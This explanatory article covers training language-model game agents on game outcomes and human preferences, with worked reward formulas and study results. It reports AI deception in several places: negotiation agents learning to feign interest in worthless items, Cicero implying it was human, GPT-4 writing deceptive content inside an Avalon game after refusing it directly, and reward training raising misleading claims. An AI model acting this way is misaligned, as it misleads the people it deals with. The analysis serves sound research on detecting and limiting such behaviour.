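# Training language-model game agents on both human preferences and game results

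## What the agent plays and the two signals it is trained on

A language-model game agent is a program in which a large language model reads the state of a game and writes the next message, chooses the next move, or does both. Games suit this research because they are easy to repeat, usually easy to score, and harmless to lose. *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Game Agents* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) sorts the field by genre. It places Diplomacy, Werewolf, Avalon and the social simulator SOTOPIA among role-playing games, where the agent has to speak and act in an assigned character. Talk complicates training. A chess program can learn from results alone, but an agent that bargains or bluffs also writes messages, and people prefer some messages to others.

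Researchers therefore use two signals. The outcome reward is a number computed from the game's result. The preference signal represents what people approve of or do themselves. Researchers combined the two before today's large models existed. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained small neural networks to copy human negotiators, then trained them further to win more points.

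### The games

Lewis and colleagues built the simplest game. Two players see the same pool of five to seven books, hats and balls, and each has private point values for the items that add up to 10 over the whole pool. They negotiate in free text, then separately record the agreed division. Each player's score is the value of the items they get, but both score zero if their records conflict or if they give up, which they may do after ten turns. Of the 5,808 conversations the researchers collected between people, 80.1% ended in agreement, and the average score was 6.0.

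Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players each control a European power on the eve of the First World War. The game uses no dice. Players talk freely, then submit orders to their units, and each tries to capture a majority of the supply centres, which are specific regions on the map. The powers start roughly equal, so a player needs allies, but players win as individuals, so alliances break. Cicero, which Meta introduced in 2022, is the best-known language agent for the full game. In the "gunboat" variant, players send no messages.

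Werewolf and Avalon are games of hidden identity. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares models using a version of Werewolf with eight players, two of whom are secretly werewolves. Each night, the werewolves pick a victim, a Doctor protects one player and a Seer learns one player's role. Each day, the survivors debate and vote to exile someone. The village wins by removing both werewolves, and the werewolves win once there are as many of them as villagers. Teammates win or lose together, so a player who dies on the first night can still win.

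Avalon replaces killing with missions. A leader proposes a team, everyone votes on it, and the chosen members secretly pass or fail the mission. One vote to fail is usually enough to make the mission fail. Evil wins if three of the five missions fail. If three succeed, the Assassin gets one guess at which player is Merlin, the good player who has known every evil player's identity from the start, and evil wins if the guess is correct (Light, Cai and colleagues, 2023, *AvalonBench*).

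*SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu et al., 2023) places two characters in a shared scene and gives each a private goal, such as selling a chair for $90 to someone who wants to pay $80. The characters speak, gesture or act for at most 20 turns. The game has no winner, but a judge scores each character at the end on seven scales: goal completion, believability, knowledge gained, secrets kept, the relationship, social rules and material benefit.

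### What the outcome reward measures

The outcome reward is a score out of 10 in Deal or No Deal, a win or a count of supply centres in Diplomacy, and a team win or loss in Werewolf and Avalon. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues argue for judging models by such results because human and model judges apply inconsistent standards and tend to favour long or flattering answers. This is a fair point, but a result also depends on many things besides what the agent said.

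Their Werewolf tests show how large that share can be. When one model played all eight seats under standard rules, the village won 73.4% of 500 games. Four rule changes brought this down to 56.7%. Under the standard rules, an agent that draws a villager's role is therefore rewarded partly for the role it drew.

Diplomacy is a starker case. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu et al., 2024) ran 180 games among copies of Cicero and varied which messages got through. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 supply centres, while the best messaging condition added 0.2, with an interval that includes zero. Cicero has a strong planner that picks its moves, and games against people may differ, but in that setting an agent would learn next to nothing about how to talk from the final score.

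SOTOPIA does not clearly separate the two signals, because researchers use a judge's score as the game result. No rule computes whether a character reached its goal, so a person or a model reads the transcript and rates the character's success from 0 to 10.

### Four things that go by the name of human preference

"Human preference" covers at least four separate quantities: how much people like a reply, how likely they would be to write it, how much they enjoy a game against the agent, and how well the agent follows its makers' rules. Each needs its own data, because people can like a reply they would be unlikely to write and enjoy a game against an opponent that breaks every rule its makers set.

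The most familiar signal is a rater's approval. Someone outside the game reads a transcript and picks the better of two replies or gives a score. Zhou and colleagues had crowd workers rate 200 SOTOPIA episodes on eleven-point scales and found moderate agreement among the raters (a kappa of 0.503, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Comparisons and scores measure only approval, and they depend on what the rater sees.

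Recorded games can be used to measure how closely an agent resembles human players, based on how probable its choices are given what people did in similar positions. The records don't show whether anyone approved of what the players did, and people make poor bargains and are sometimes rude. On SOTOPIA's 20 hardest scenarios, human players facing GPT-4 averaged −0.60 on the social-rules scale, where 0 means no violations, while GPT-4 scored 0. The sample was small, at 40 conversations, but a GPT-4 that acted more like the human players would have scored lower on that scale.

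Conversely, an expert can see merit in play that is unlike a human's. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) collects the observations of Markus Zijlstra, an expert Diplomacy player who worked on Cicero. Meta's gunboat agent Diplodocus repeatedly chose plans that experienced players avoid, such as playing Germany, traditionally an army power, mainly as a naval one. According to the paper, Zijlstra adopted some of these ideas in his own play, with some hesitation.

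Adherence to stated values is measured against a written rule, for instance that the agent must not claim to be human or must keep its promises. Labels mark whether each message follows the rule. SOTOPIA's social-rules score is similar, but it covers laws and manners in general rather than a list written for the agent. Wongkamjan and colleagues use a more exact measure for Diplomacy. They count a broken commitment whenever a player promises an order that is missing from the player's final orders. They also ask human players to mark which of their own messages are deceptive. The two labels can differ. For example, Germany might promise England a move to Sweden, then send the unit to Denmark because of a threat from France and forget to tell England. Germany has then broken the commitment without ever meaning to deceive.

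That leaves the satisfaction of the agent's human opponent or partner, which only that person can report. A questionnaire after the game would measure it, and counting the people who quit or ask for another round would give a rougher measure. There is little evidence on this. Lewis and colleagues report no such questionnaire, but they noticed that people often took zero points rather than give in to a stubborn agent, and that partners were frustrated when the agent opened with "I agree" and then made a counter-offer.

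Human ratings are slow and cost money, so many projects ask a language model to judge instead. How well the model matches human ratings depends on what it is rating. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4's scores with human scores for conversations that models had played. The correlation was 0.71 for goal completion and 0.56 for relationship, but only 0.33 for social rules and 0.22 for secrets, where GPT-4 was often more lenient than people. Agreement was therefore weakest on the scales closest to stated values. These figures are for a 2023 model. A newer model may do better, but its scores would have to be compared with human ratings to confirm that.

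The distinction matters for training because *SOTOPIA-π* (2024) uses GPT-4's ratings as the training signal and collects human ratings as a check. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) keeps the same seven scales. The overall score is the plain average of these scales. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, four models ranged from 4.10 to 7.62 on goal completion but only from −0.11 to −0.07 on social rules. With a spread that small, the average is almost no help in identifying which model keeps the rules.

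### How a signal changes the agent

Let *x* be everything the agent can see at its turn, including its private values and the conversation so far, and let *y* be the message or move it produces. The policy π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the agent produces *y* given *x*. The formulas below follow *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026), with small changes of notation.

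A reward model turns comparisons into scores. It assigns a number *r*(*x*, *y*) to each reply, and the Bradley-Terry formula converts the gap between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers reply *y*₁ to reply *y*₂:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two replies score 1.5 and 0.5, the predicted chance that a rater picks the first is 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing. A reward-model score therefore has no natural zero. It is also not measured in game points, so anyone who wants to add it to a deal worth 8 out of 10 has to decide how to convert one to the other. A reward model trained on the choices of outside readers predicts what outside readers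 will approve of, and the other negotiator may disagree with them.

The policy gradient is the rule that changes the agent. In its basic form, with θ for the model's adjustable parameters, *J* for expected reward, *R* for the reward received and μ for the average reward so far, it is

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\big[(R-\mu)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

*R* can be a game result, a rating or a blend of the two, and the arithmetic is the same. Suppose the average deal is worth 6. After a deal worth 8, training makes everything the agent wrote in that conversation more likely, with weight 2. After a deal worth 4, it makes everything less likely, with weight −2. Lewis and colleagues multiply the weight by 0.95 for each step back from the end, so a word ten steps before the end gets about 60% of the full weight. A clumsy sentence in a successful negotiation still becomes more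 likely along with the good ones, which is the problem that turn-level training addresses.

Pursuing reward alone can also pull the agent away from normal language. Lewis and colleagues saw this when they updated both negotiators at once, and they froze one of them. The common remedy today is a KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. Training then maximises

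$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where π_ref is a fixed reference policy and β sets the price of leaving it. The best policy under this objective takes each reference probability, multiplies it by *e* to the power *r*/β, and rescales the results to sum to one. Say the reference policy bluffs 10% of the time and a bluff earns 2 points more than an honest offer. With β at 2, the trained agent bluffs 23% of the time. With β at 0.5, it bluffs 86% of the time.

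The penalty's effect depends on the reference policy, π_ref. If π_ref is an imitation policy, which copies recorded human play, the penalty is itself a preference signal for resemblance to human play, and some Diplomacy planners use it as one. If π_ref is a general-purpose chat model, the penalty preserves a chat assistant's habits, which may have little to do with how people play.

In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the agent makes several attempts from the same starting point. GRPO then calculates each attempt's advantage, or how much better it did than expected, by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Because the group's average serves as the expected reward, training does not need a second network to estimate it.

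### One negotiation, played three ways

In an invented example of the two signals, the pool holds one book, two hats and three balls. The book is worth nothing to the agent, and each hat and each ball is worth 2. The book is worth 4 to its partner, each hat is worth 3 and the balls are worth nothing. A reader who can see both sets of values rates the agent's conduct from 0 to 10.

| What the agent writes | Agreed division | Agent's points | Partner's points | Reader's rating |
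|---|---|---|---|---|
| A curt demand: "Balls and hats for me." The partner digs in over the hats. | Agent: balls. Partner: book, both hats. | 6 | 10 | 5 |
| A bluff: "I really need the book." After an objection: "Fine, keep it, but then I get both hats." | Agent: balls, both hats. Partner: book. | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| A friendly remark: "The book is yours, you obviously like it. One hat each?" | Agent: balls, one hat. Partner: book, one hat. | 8 | 7 | 8 |

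Compared with the curt demand, the bluff raises the deal value by 4 and lowers the rating by 3. The friendly remark raises both. If GRPO treats the three conversations as one group, the bluff gets an advantage of +1.22 on deal value and −1.22 on the rating. The friendly remark gets +1.22 on the rating but 0 on deal value, because its deal value of 8 points is the group average. An agent trained on deal value alone would therefore learn to bluff more often, and this group would not encourage it to make the friendly remark.

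The rating depends on whether the reader can see the private values. If they are hidden, the bluff looks like a generous concession, because the agent seems to have given up a book it wanted. That reader might well rate the bluff above the curt demand, and the reward model would then learn to give bluffs higher scores.

A real agent has bluffed in a similar way. In a conversation printed by Lewis and colleagues, their agent valued two hats at 5 each and the four books and the ball at 0. It asked for everything except the ball, was refused, and then offered the worthless books as a concession. It scored 10 and its human partner scored 6. Nobody had programmed the tactic, and the human negotiators in the training data were generally honest. How often the two signals conflict in practice has to be measured.

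### When deception is a legitimate move

Some of these games cannot be played well without deceiving people. A werewolf who admits to being one is likely to lose. In Avalon, both teams mislead. Evil players pose as good, and Merlin hides what he knows. Light and colleagues point out that ordinary good players also often pretend to have secret knowledge so that the Assassin picks the wrong target. A penalty on every false statement would weaken play on both teams.

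Deception is legitimate when the rules or the agent's assigned role allow it, when it concerns matters inside the game, such as plans, roles or private values, and when the people being deceived know what kind of game they have joined. It is a fault if it fails any of these conditions or breaks a stricter promise made by the agent's developers.

Cicero's record contains both kinds. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of deceptive behaviour in AI systems, describes how Cicero betrayed allies once the alliances stopped serving its aim of winning, which any Diplomacy player expects. The survey also recounts a game in which Cicero went offline for ten minutes and, when a human player asked where it had been, gave an answer implying that it was a person with a girlfriend. That lie was about what Cicero was rather than what it planned to do with its armies, and no rule of Diplomacy covers it.

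Two papers judge Cicero's betrayals differently, and each verdict is sound by its own standard. *AI Deception* counts the betrayals as a failure because Meta had set out to build an honest agent. Wongkamjan and colleagues apply the customs of Diplomacy, treating skilled deception as part of mastering the game, and rate Cicero lower for being less deceptive than the people it played.

Deal or No Deal is a borderline case of acceptable deception. Its instructions told players to get as many points as they could, and pretending to want a worthless book breaks no rule. But the crowd workers had not signed up for a bluffing game, and the researchers had told them that their partners were human. In SOTOPIA, what is acceptable depends on the scene. Its scoring rewards a character for keeping a secret and penalises one for breaking social norms, so a character may be right to withhold information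 but wrong to lie about it. Raters need to know the rules and the agent's role before they score a transcript, or they may penalise an agent playing a werewolf for deception that the role calls for.

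## Checking whether the two signals conflict

A developer can check whether the outcome reward and the preference signal conflict before training anything. To do this, the developer scores a few hundred of the current agent's conversations on both signals and compares the scores. If the signals agree, the developer can train on the one that is cheaper to collect and use the other as a test. If they disagree, the conversations where the scores differ show what training is likely to make worse.

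### How to run the check

The untrained agent plays first, against people if possible and otherwise against the partner it will train with. The developer records each result, and raters who know the rules and the agent's role score each transcript. Ranking the conversations once by result and once by rating gives Spearman's rank correlation:

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here *n* is the number of conversations and *d* is the difference between a conversation's two ranks. The formula assumes no ties. A ρ of 1 means both signals put the conversations in the same order, −1 means opposite orders, and 0 means no relation. Ranks suit this comparison because the two signals have no common unit.

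The rest of the check works on single replies. At some point in a conversation, the agent writes several candidate replies. A reply has no game score of its own, so the developer has a model play the game to the end several times from each candidate and averages the results to get an expected score. The developer then looks up the rating of the candidate with the best expected score, and the expected score of the candidate with the best rating. Lewis and colleagues call the simulated endings rollouts. Their agent used them to choose its messages, with ten candidates and five endings for each, and the same numbers work for this check.

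Picking the best of several replies approximates training with less compute, since both move the agent towards whatever scores highest. The correlation between the two signals gives mediocre conversations as much weight as excellent ones, so on its own it can miss cases where both signals score bad conversations low but rank the best ones differently.

Suppose a negotiating agent writes eight candidate replies to the same message. All the numbers here are invented.

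| Reply | Expected deal value | Reader's rating |
|---|---|---|
| A. Repeats its last demand | 2 | 1 |
| B. Refuses without a counter-offer | 3 | 3 |
| C. Accepts a poor offer | 4 | 4 |
| D. Proposes an even split without asking anything | 5 | 5 |
| E. Asks which items the partner wants most | 6 | 7 |
| F. Proposes a trade that suits both | 7 | 8 |
| G. Proposes the same trade and presses for one more item | 8 | 6 |
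| H. Pretends to want a worthless item, then gives it up | 9 | 2 |

The squared rank differences add up to 48, so ρ is 1 − 288/504, or 0.43, which looks like mild agreement. The next table gives the average result of picking the best reply when the agent has written one, two, four or all eight of these replies.

| Replies to pick from | Picked by deal value: deal value | Picked by deal value: rating | Picked by rating: rating | Picked by rating: deal value |
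|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 5.1 | 6.0 | 6.1 |
| 4 | 8.2 | 4.3 | 7.2 | 6.7 |
| 8 | 9.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 7.0 |

Mild selection on deal value improves the rating too, because it weeds out the repeated demand and the flat refusal. Stronger selection picks the bluff, and the rating falls sharply. Selection on the rating never lowers deal value in this example. A developer with these numbers would expect a short run of outcome training to raise both deal value and the rating, and a long run to teach the agent to bluff.

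Eight conversations are far too few for this check. If the signals are unrelated, ρ still typically differs from zero by about 1/√(*n* − 1), which is 0.38 for eight conversations and 0.07 for two hundred. Chance differences in role or item values add noise, so the comparison should stay within one scenario and role. Failed negotiations score zero and probably annoy the reader too, which raises the correlation, so it helps to compute the correlation with and without them.

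Two limits are harder to remove. First, the check covers only replies that the agent already writes. Without reply H, ρ in the example would be 0.89 and nothing would look wrong, but the agent might still learn the bluff later. The developer has to repeat the check on saved versions of the agent during training. Second, the simulated endings depend on a simulated partner. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, warn that simulated people have quirks that real people lack, so an agent trained on them may not transfer well.

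### Four patterns to look for

Few researchers have run this exact check, but several experiments come close to it. Their results fall into four patterns.

| Pattern | What the scores look like | What the transcripts look like |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | Replies picked by either signal score above average on the other | Fewer blunders and more finished games |
| Over-compromise | Replies picked for approval or for likeness to human play earn fewer points | Quick acceptance, with the partner getting the better half |
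| Language drift | The game score rises against the training partner but not against people | Repeated demands, or conventions that only copies of the agent follow |
| Deception | The game score rises, approval may rise with it, and so does the count of false statements | Claims that contradict the agent's private values or the facts it received |

### When both signals improve together

A weak agent can improve on both signals at once, because the same blunders lose it points and confuse its partner. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, found this when they returned to Deal or No Deal with GPT-3.5. They changed the game by changing what each player earns. If *X* is the value of a player's own items and *Y* is the value of the partner's items to the partner, the player's reward is

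$$R = X+\lambda Y$$

Setting λ to 0 gives the original game. With λ at 1, both players want the largest joint total, so the game is fully cooperative. With λ at −1, one player's gain is the other's loss.

In each training round, two copies of the model played 500 games, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the conversations that scored above average. They ran up to ten rounds. In the original game, the average score against people rose from 0.8 to 4.9 out of 10. In the cooperative game, it rose from 4.6 to a peak of 11.6 out of 19, then began to decline before the tenth round.

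The messages also became more reliable. GPT-4 read the self-play conversations and marked a message as inconsistent if it misstated the player's values, proposed an impossible division or contradicted what the players had agreed. The share of inconsistent messages fell from 27% to 6% in the original game and from 24% to 4% in the cooperative one. The researchers labelled 100 messages by hand to check GPT-4's labels, and the two agreed on 92.

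The agent scored higher against people because it finished more games. In the original game, the share of games with people that ended in a deal rose from 13.3% to 76.5%. Liao and colleagues found a correlation of 0.29 between the number of training rounds and the score against people over all games. When they excluded failed games, the correlation was −0.04, so later versions of the agent closed more deals but got no more out of each one. Only 49% of the games with people ended in a division that left no way to raise one side's score without lowering the other's. The untrained model repeatedly invented items and forgot its own values, and training removed those errors but did not teach the model to bargain.

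The two signals will probably stop agreeing in this way as the agent improves. GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on 300 human games scored 4.8 against people before any self-play. Two rounds of self-play raised its score to 5.7, and a third lowered it to 5.5. GPT-4 scored 4.3 in self-play with no additional training. A developer who starts from a stronger model has fewer blunders to remove and should expect to see any conflict between the signals sooner.

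The evidence for this pattern is good within its setting, since it includes 1,175 conversations between people and models, but it covers only one trained model and one family of games. It also compares game scores with consistency. Liao and colleagues report no ratings of the agent by the people who played with it, though other researchers have collected such ratings for trained Werewolf agents.

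### When the agent gives too much away

The imitation agent that Lewis and colleagues trained on human negotiations is the clearest case of over-compromise. It averaged 4.7 points against people, who averaged 5.8. In the negotiations that ended in a deal, it averaged 6.2 points and they averaged 7.6.

Imitation itself is part of the cause. People can word a counter-offer in many more ways than an acceptance. A model of human messages divides the probability of a counter-offer among all its wordings, so a plain acceptance is often the most likely single reply. The agent can then accept more readily than the people it copied, even if acceptances are not overrepresented in its training data.

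Lewis and colleagues tried two remedies, separately and together. The first was reinforcement learning on the deal value, in conversation with a fixed copy of the imitation agent. The second used rollouts to choose each of the imitation agent's messages, without further training. These averages count failed deals as zero.

| Agent | Points against the imitation agent | Points against people | People's points | Games with people that ended in a deal |
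|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Rollouts | 7.3 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Both | 8.3 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% |

Every remedy helped against the imitation agent, and combining them helped most, but only the rollouts agent earned more than plain imitation when playing against people. The combined agent got excellent terms, averaging 8.0 points per deal, but it closed fewer deals. It tended to keep rephrasing the same demand, which worked on the simulated partner because it gave in easily, whereas people walked away.

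This result complicates the idea that points and preferences conflict. The combined agent lost points with people because they disliked how it bargained, so the real outcome reward already reflected their preferences, while the simulated reward did not. The experiment is direct evidence of both over-compromise and overcorrection in bargaining with real people, but it is only one study, done in 2017 with small networks.

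Modern agents usually start from a chat model, which its developers have trained on examples of good answers and then, typically, on human preferences. This training might also make an agent too accommodating. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) offers a large but indirect test of this, using 120 pairs of open models. Each pair contained a base model, which had only learned to continue text, and the chat model that the same developer had released alongside it.

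The researchers showed both models the rules and history of a game up to a person's decision. They then correlated the probabilities each model gave to the possible choices, such as "accept" and "reject", with what the person did. The data covered 10,050 decisions from bargaining, persuasion, price negotiation and two repeated matrix games, in which both players pick one of two options each round and the payoffs depend on the pair of choices. After dropping pairs that gave unusable or uninformative predictions, the researchers had 235 comparisons. The base model predicted people better in 213 of them.

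The ratio counts wins, so it does not measure the size of the base models' advantage. In bargaining, the median gain in correlation was 0.22 for the smallest models and 0.36 for the largest. In the repeated matrix games, it was only 0.04 to 0.11. Prompt format does not explain the result, since base models still won about five to one when both models received identical prompts.

The base models' advantage depended on the players having a history with each other. In the first round, the chat models led in bargaining (61 to 32), negotiation (39 to 33) and persuasion (30 to 23). From the second round on, the base models led in the same games by 82 to 4, 56 to 1 and 31 to 8. Chat models also predicted better in one-shot matrix games (57 to 14) and in choices between lotteries (62 to 28). Shapira and colleagues infer that preference training shifts a model's predictions towards what people endorse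 and away from what they do once they have a grudge or a reputation to protect. The reversal is evidence against the simpler explanation that chat training just damages the model, because damage should have made predictions worse everywhere.

Shapira and colleagues found a gap between how much people approve of a model and how closely its play resembles a human's. This does not show that chat models lose games. They point out that predicting people and playing well are different skills, since a perfectly rational player's moves would be a poor prediction of a human's. They also did not measure whether chat models accept too many offers. An agent that needs to anticipate a partner over many rounds may do better using a base model for those predictions.

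Making an agent more like a human player can also lower its win rate. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Avalon's Game of Thoughts*, built an Avalon agent that reasons in private, drafts a message, considers how the other players would take it and then revises it. The agent's messages were long and formal, unlike those of human players. Its success rate fell from 83.3% to 77.8% when it was told to speak more like a person, and to 70.0% when it was also told to think like one. These changes came from instructions, so they are weak evidence of what training on human play would do. The study also shows a model without the private reasoning steps revealing that it was Merlin, which helps the Assassin guess correctly. This is another form of over-compromise, in which the agent gives away information rather than items.

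### When the language drifts

Lewis and colleagues ran a partial version of the cross-scoring check on their own agents. They measured how well the agents that chose messages for expected points still predicted human messages. One measure was the average rank of a human message among 2,083 real messages from the test set, where a lower number means a more human-like agent. The imitation agent's average was 522, and it rose to 844 when the agent picked the best of ten candidates by expected points.

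Reinforcement learning left that rank almost unchanged at 518 but raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts human text, from 5.47 to 5.86. To limit this drift, the researchers made one supervised update on human conversations after every four reinforcement-learning updates. They published no comparison without the supervised updates, so it is unclear how much those updates helped.

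Lewis and colleagues point out that a worse score on resemblance may reflect a different choice of what to say rather than worse language. When they read the agents' original sentences, they found that the great majority were fluent English. An agent can, for example, make a stubborn demand in good English that most people would not write. The developer therefore has to check grammar and bargaining choices separately.

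In the strictly competitive game that Liao and colleagues tested, with λ at −1, the model learned over several rounds of self-play to end the game by claiming the items its partner should get instead of its own. Two copies with this habit still make matching claims, so the agreement rate in self-play rose. The model's claims clash with those of a partner who doesn't share the habit. In preliminary tests with people, it failed to reach a deal in about 95% of games, and against GPT-4 it showed no improvement during training.

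The researchers trace this to a shortage of good examples. The untrained model seldom reached agreement, and a player in the competitive version earns a positive score only by beating the partner, so few conversations passed the filter. Some of those had succeeded by accident, and the model learned to imitate them too. Diplomacy agents trained purely by self-play have also failed when they played with people.

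A shrinking vocabulary is a weaker warning sign. In the original version of the game, conversations became shorter and used fewer distinct words during training, yet scores against people rose sixfold. Cooperative training made conversations longer. A gap between the agent's score with its training partner and its score with a stranger is the reliable sign of drift, and a developer can measure it without raters.

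There is solid evidence that self-play can produce private conventions, but it is less clear how often this happens in large language models. Liao and colleagues suggest that ten rounds may have been too few for drift to appear in the other two versions of the game, or that better language models are less prone to it, but their experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

### When the agent deceives

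The agent that pretended to want worthless books learned the tactic from points alone. To find such cases in bulk, a developer needs a rule that separates deception from error. Kenton and colleagues adapt one from the study of animal signals. An agent deceives when a person takes its message to mean something false and responds in a way that would be appropriate if it were true, and that response benefits the agent. Silence counts if it has the same effect. Benefit can mean a higher reward, so nobody has to decide what the agent intended.

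A false statement that brings no benefit is an error under this rule. Liao and colleagues count both lies about item values and impossible proposals as inconsistent messages, so the fall in their count does not show how many of the remaining false statements brought a benefit. To find out, the developer can use rollouts to compare the expected score of a false message with that of a truthful version. If the false message scores much higher, outcome training will favour the lie.

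El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, measured what happens to truthfulness when models compete for an audience. The models had three tasks: selling a product, winning votes for a candidate, and drawing engagement with a post about a news story. Each model writes a single message and nobody replies, so the tasks are not games in the strict sense. The audience consisted of 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, who chose between two messages.

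The researchers trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. One method fine-tuned the model on the messages that the audience preferred. The other, which they call text feedback, also trained it to predict the audience's comments. The researchers then used GPT-4o to check each message for false or misleading claims against the product description, biography or article behind it. The table gives the results for text feedback. The gain is the percentage of the time that the audience chose the trained model over its untrained version, minus 50%.

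| Task and model | Gain in audience choices (percentage points) | Misleading messages before training | Misleading messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.78% | 5.53% |

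Five of the six rows show a rise in misleading messages, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the article's figure was at least 78. But the sixth row shows a fall, and most of the rates are low.

The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look clearer than it was by combining results from different training runs. It pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share, from Llama trained with text feedback, with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, from Qwen trained with the other method. It also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, both from Llama but under different training methods. The method that produced the sales gain raised misleading pitches from 2.28% to 2.41%, which could be noise, since three measurements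 of the untrained model ranged from 1.76% to 2.54%.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with a second audience, which they described by age, income and other demographic facts instead of by biography. Misleading sales pitches rose again, by 18% on average relative to the untrained models. Election disinformation did not change on average. Disinformation on social media rose by 9%, compared with 71% for the first audience. How much an agent gains from deception seems to depend a good deal on the audience.

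Real people also preferred the trained sales pitches, choosing them over Llama's pitches from before training in 520 of 925 pairs. Fewer than 3% of the trained pitches contained a flagged claim, so most of that advantage must have come from something other than false statements. Still, this result exposes a weakness in the cross-scoring check. Success and approval rose together, so a developer who used approval as the preference signal would have found no conflict and missed the extra false claims. A buyer who cannot check a claim is like a reader who cannot see the private values, so someone who can see the facts needs to label truthfulness separately.

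The evidence that competition can increase deception is moderate. El and Zou compared each model before and after training, and people who rechecked 100 of GPT-4o's labels mostly agreed with them. But the models were small, they were trained with simulated audiences, and the size of the effect varied widely. For deception in actual negotiation games, the main evidence from training is still the examples that Lewis and colleagues found in their agents' conversations, and they did not report how often the agents deceived.

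Preference training only partly protects against deception. Wang and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-4 refused a direct request to write deceptive content, but wrote a deceptive message using the same logic when the request was part of an Avalon game. They suggest that the model may have been imitating evil players from its training text. This is a single example from a 2023 model, so it doesn't show how often refusals fail. An agent's response to a direct request may not match its behavior in a game, so developers who want to know whether it will deceive should test it in the game, in each role it may play.

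## Combining the rewards by weights, limits and alternating updates

When the rewards for human preferences and game results conflict, the developer has to decide how much of one the agent may give up to gain more of the other. Training can maximise a weighted sum of the two rewards, maximise one while keeping the other above a limit, or alternate between updates for each. The same data can produce an honest agent under one method and a bluffing agent under another.

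### The weighted sum

The simplest method gives each conversation a single reward:

$$R = w\,G + (1-w)\,P$$

*G* is the game score, *P* is the preference score for the same conversation, and *w* is a number from 0 to 1 that the developer picks. The agent trains only on the game score at *w* = 1 and only on the preference score at *w* = 0. At *w* = 0.75, one point of game score counts as much as three points of preference score. SOTOPIA-RL, a later system for social conversations, weights several social scores similarly.

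### Putting both signals on one scale

The exchange rate means little if the two signals use different units. In the invented negotiation over the book, hats and balls, the curt demand earned 6 points and a rating of 5, the bluff earned 10 points and a rating of 2, and the friendly remark earned 8 points and a rating of 8. With *w* at 0.5, the three rewards are 5.5, 6.0 and 8.0, so training favours the friendly remark. If the reader rates the same conversations from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 10, the rewards become 3.25, 5.1 and 4.4, and training favours the bluff, even though the reader's opinion hasn't changed.

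*Two is better than one* (2026) combines a reward between 0 and 1 with a measure of the model's certainty about its own text, whose size depends on the model's vocabulary. When the researchers added the two before normalising, the certainty measure outweighed the reward in the training updates by roughly a factor of ten, and accuracy fell.

The usual remedy is to standardise *G* and *P* separately within each GRPO group before adding them, with μ for a signal's group average and σ for its standard deviation:

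$$A = w\,\frac{G-\mu_G}{\sigma_G} + (1-w)\,\frac{P-\mu_P}{\sigma_P}$$

For the negotiation, with *w* at 0.5, this gives −0.61 for the curt demand, 0 for the bluff and +0.61 for the friendly remark, whichever scale the reader uses.

Ordinary GRPO standardises rewards only after adding them, and *GDPO* (2026) identifies another problem with that order. Suppose two conversations each score 1 or 0 for winning and 1 or 0 for approval. If the first wins with approval and the second does neither, their totals are 2 and 0. If the first wins without approval and the second again does neither, the totals are 1 and 0. GRPO turns both pairs into +1 and −1, so a conversation that succeeds on both counts gets the same value as one that succeeds on only one. Standardising each reward first and then adding the results with equal weight gives ±2 in the first case and ±1 in the second.

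Standardising within each group can exaggerate small differences. Ratings of 7.0, 7.1 and 7.2 produce the same advantages as ratings of 2, 5 and 8, so a difference that no reader would notice can cancel a large difference in game score. It is safer to measure each signal's average and spread once, on a few hundred conversations by the untrained agent, and keep those figures fixed, so that a one-point difference in rating offsets the same difference in game score throughout training.

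Fixed reward weights can still become a poor choice as the agent learns, so *SAW* (2026) changes them during training. In its example, a model learning to use tools soon stopped improving on correctness while its format score was still changing.

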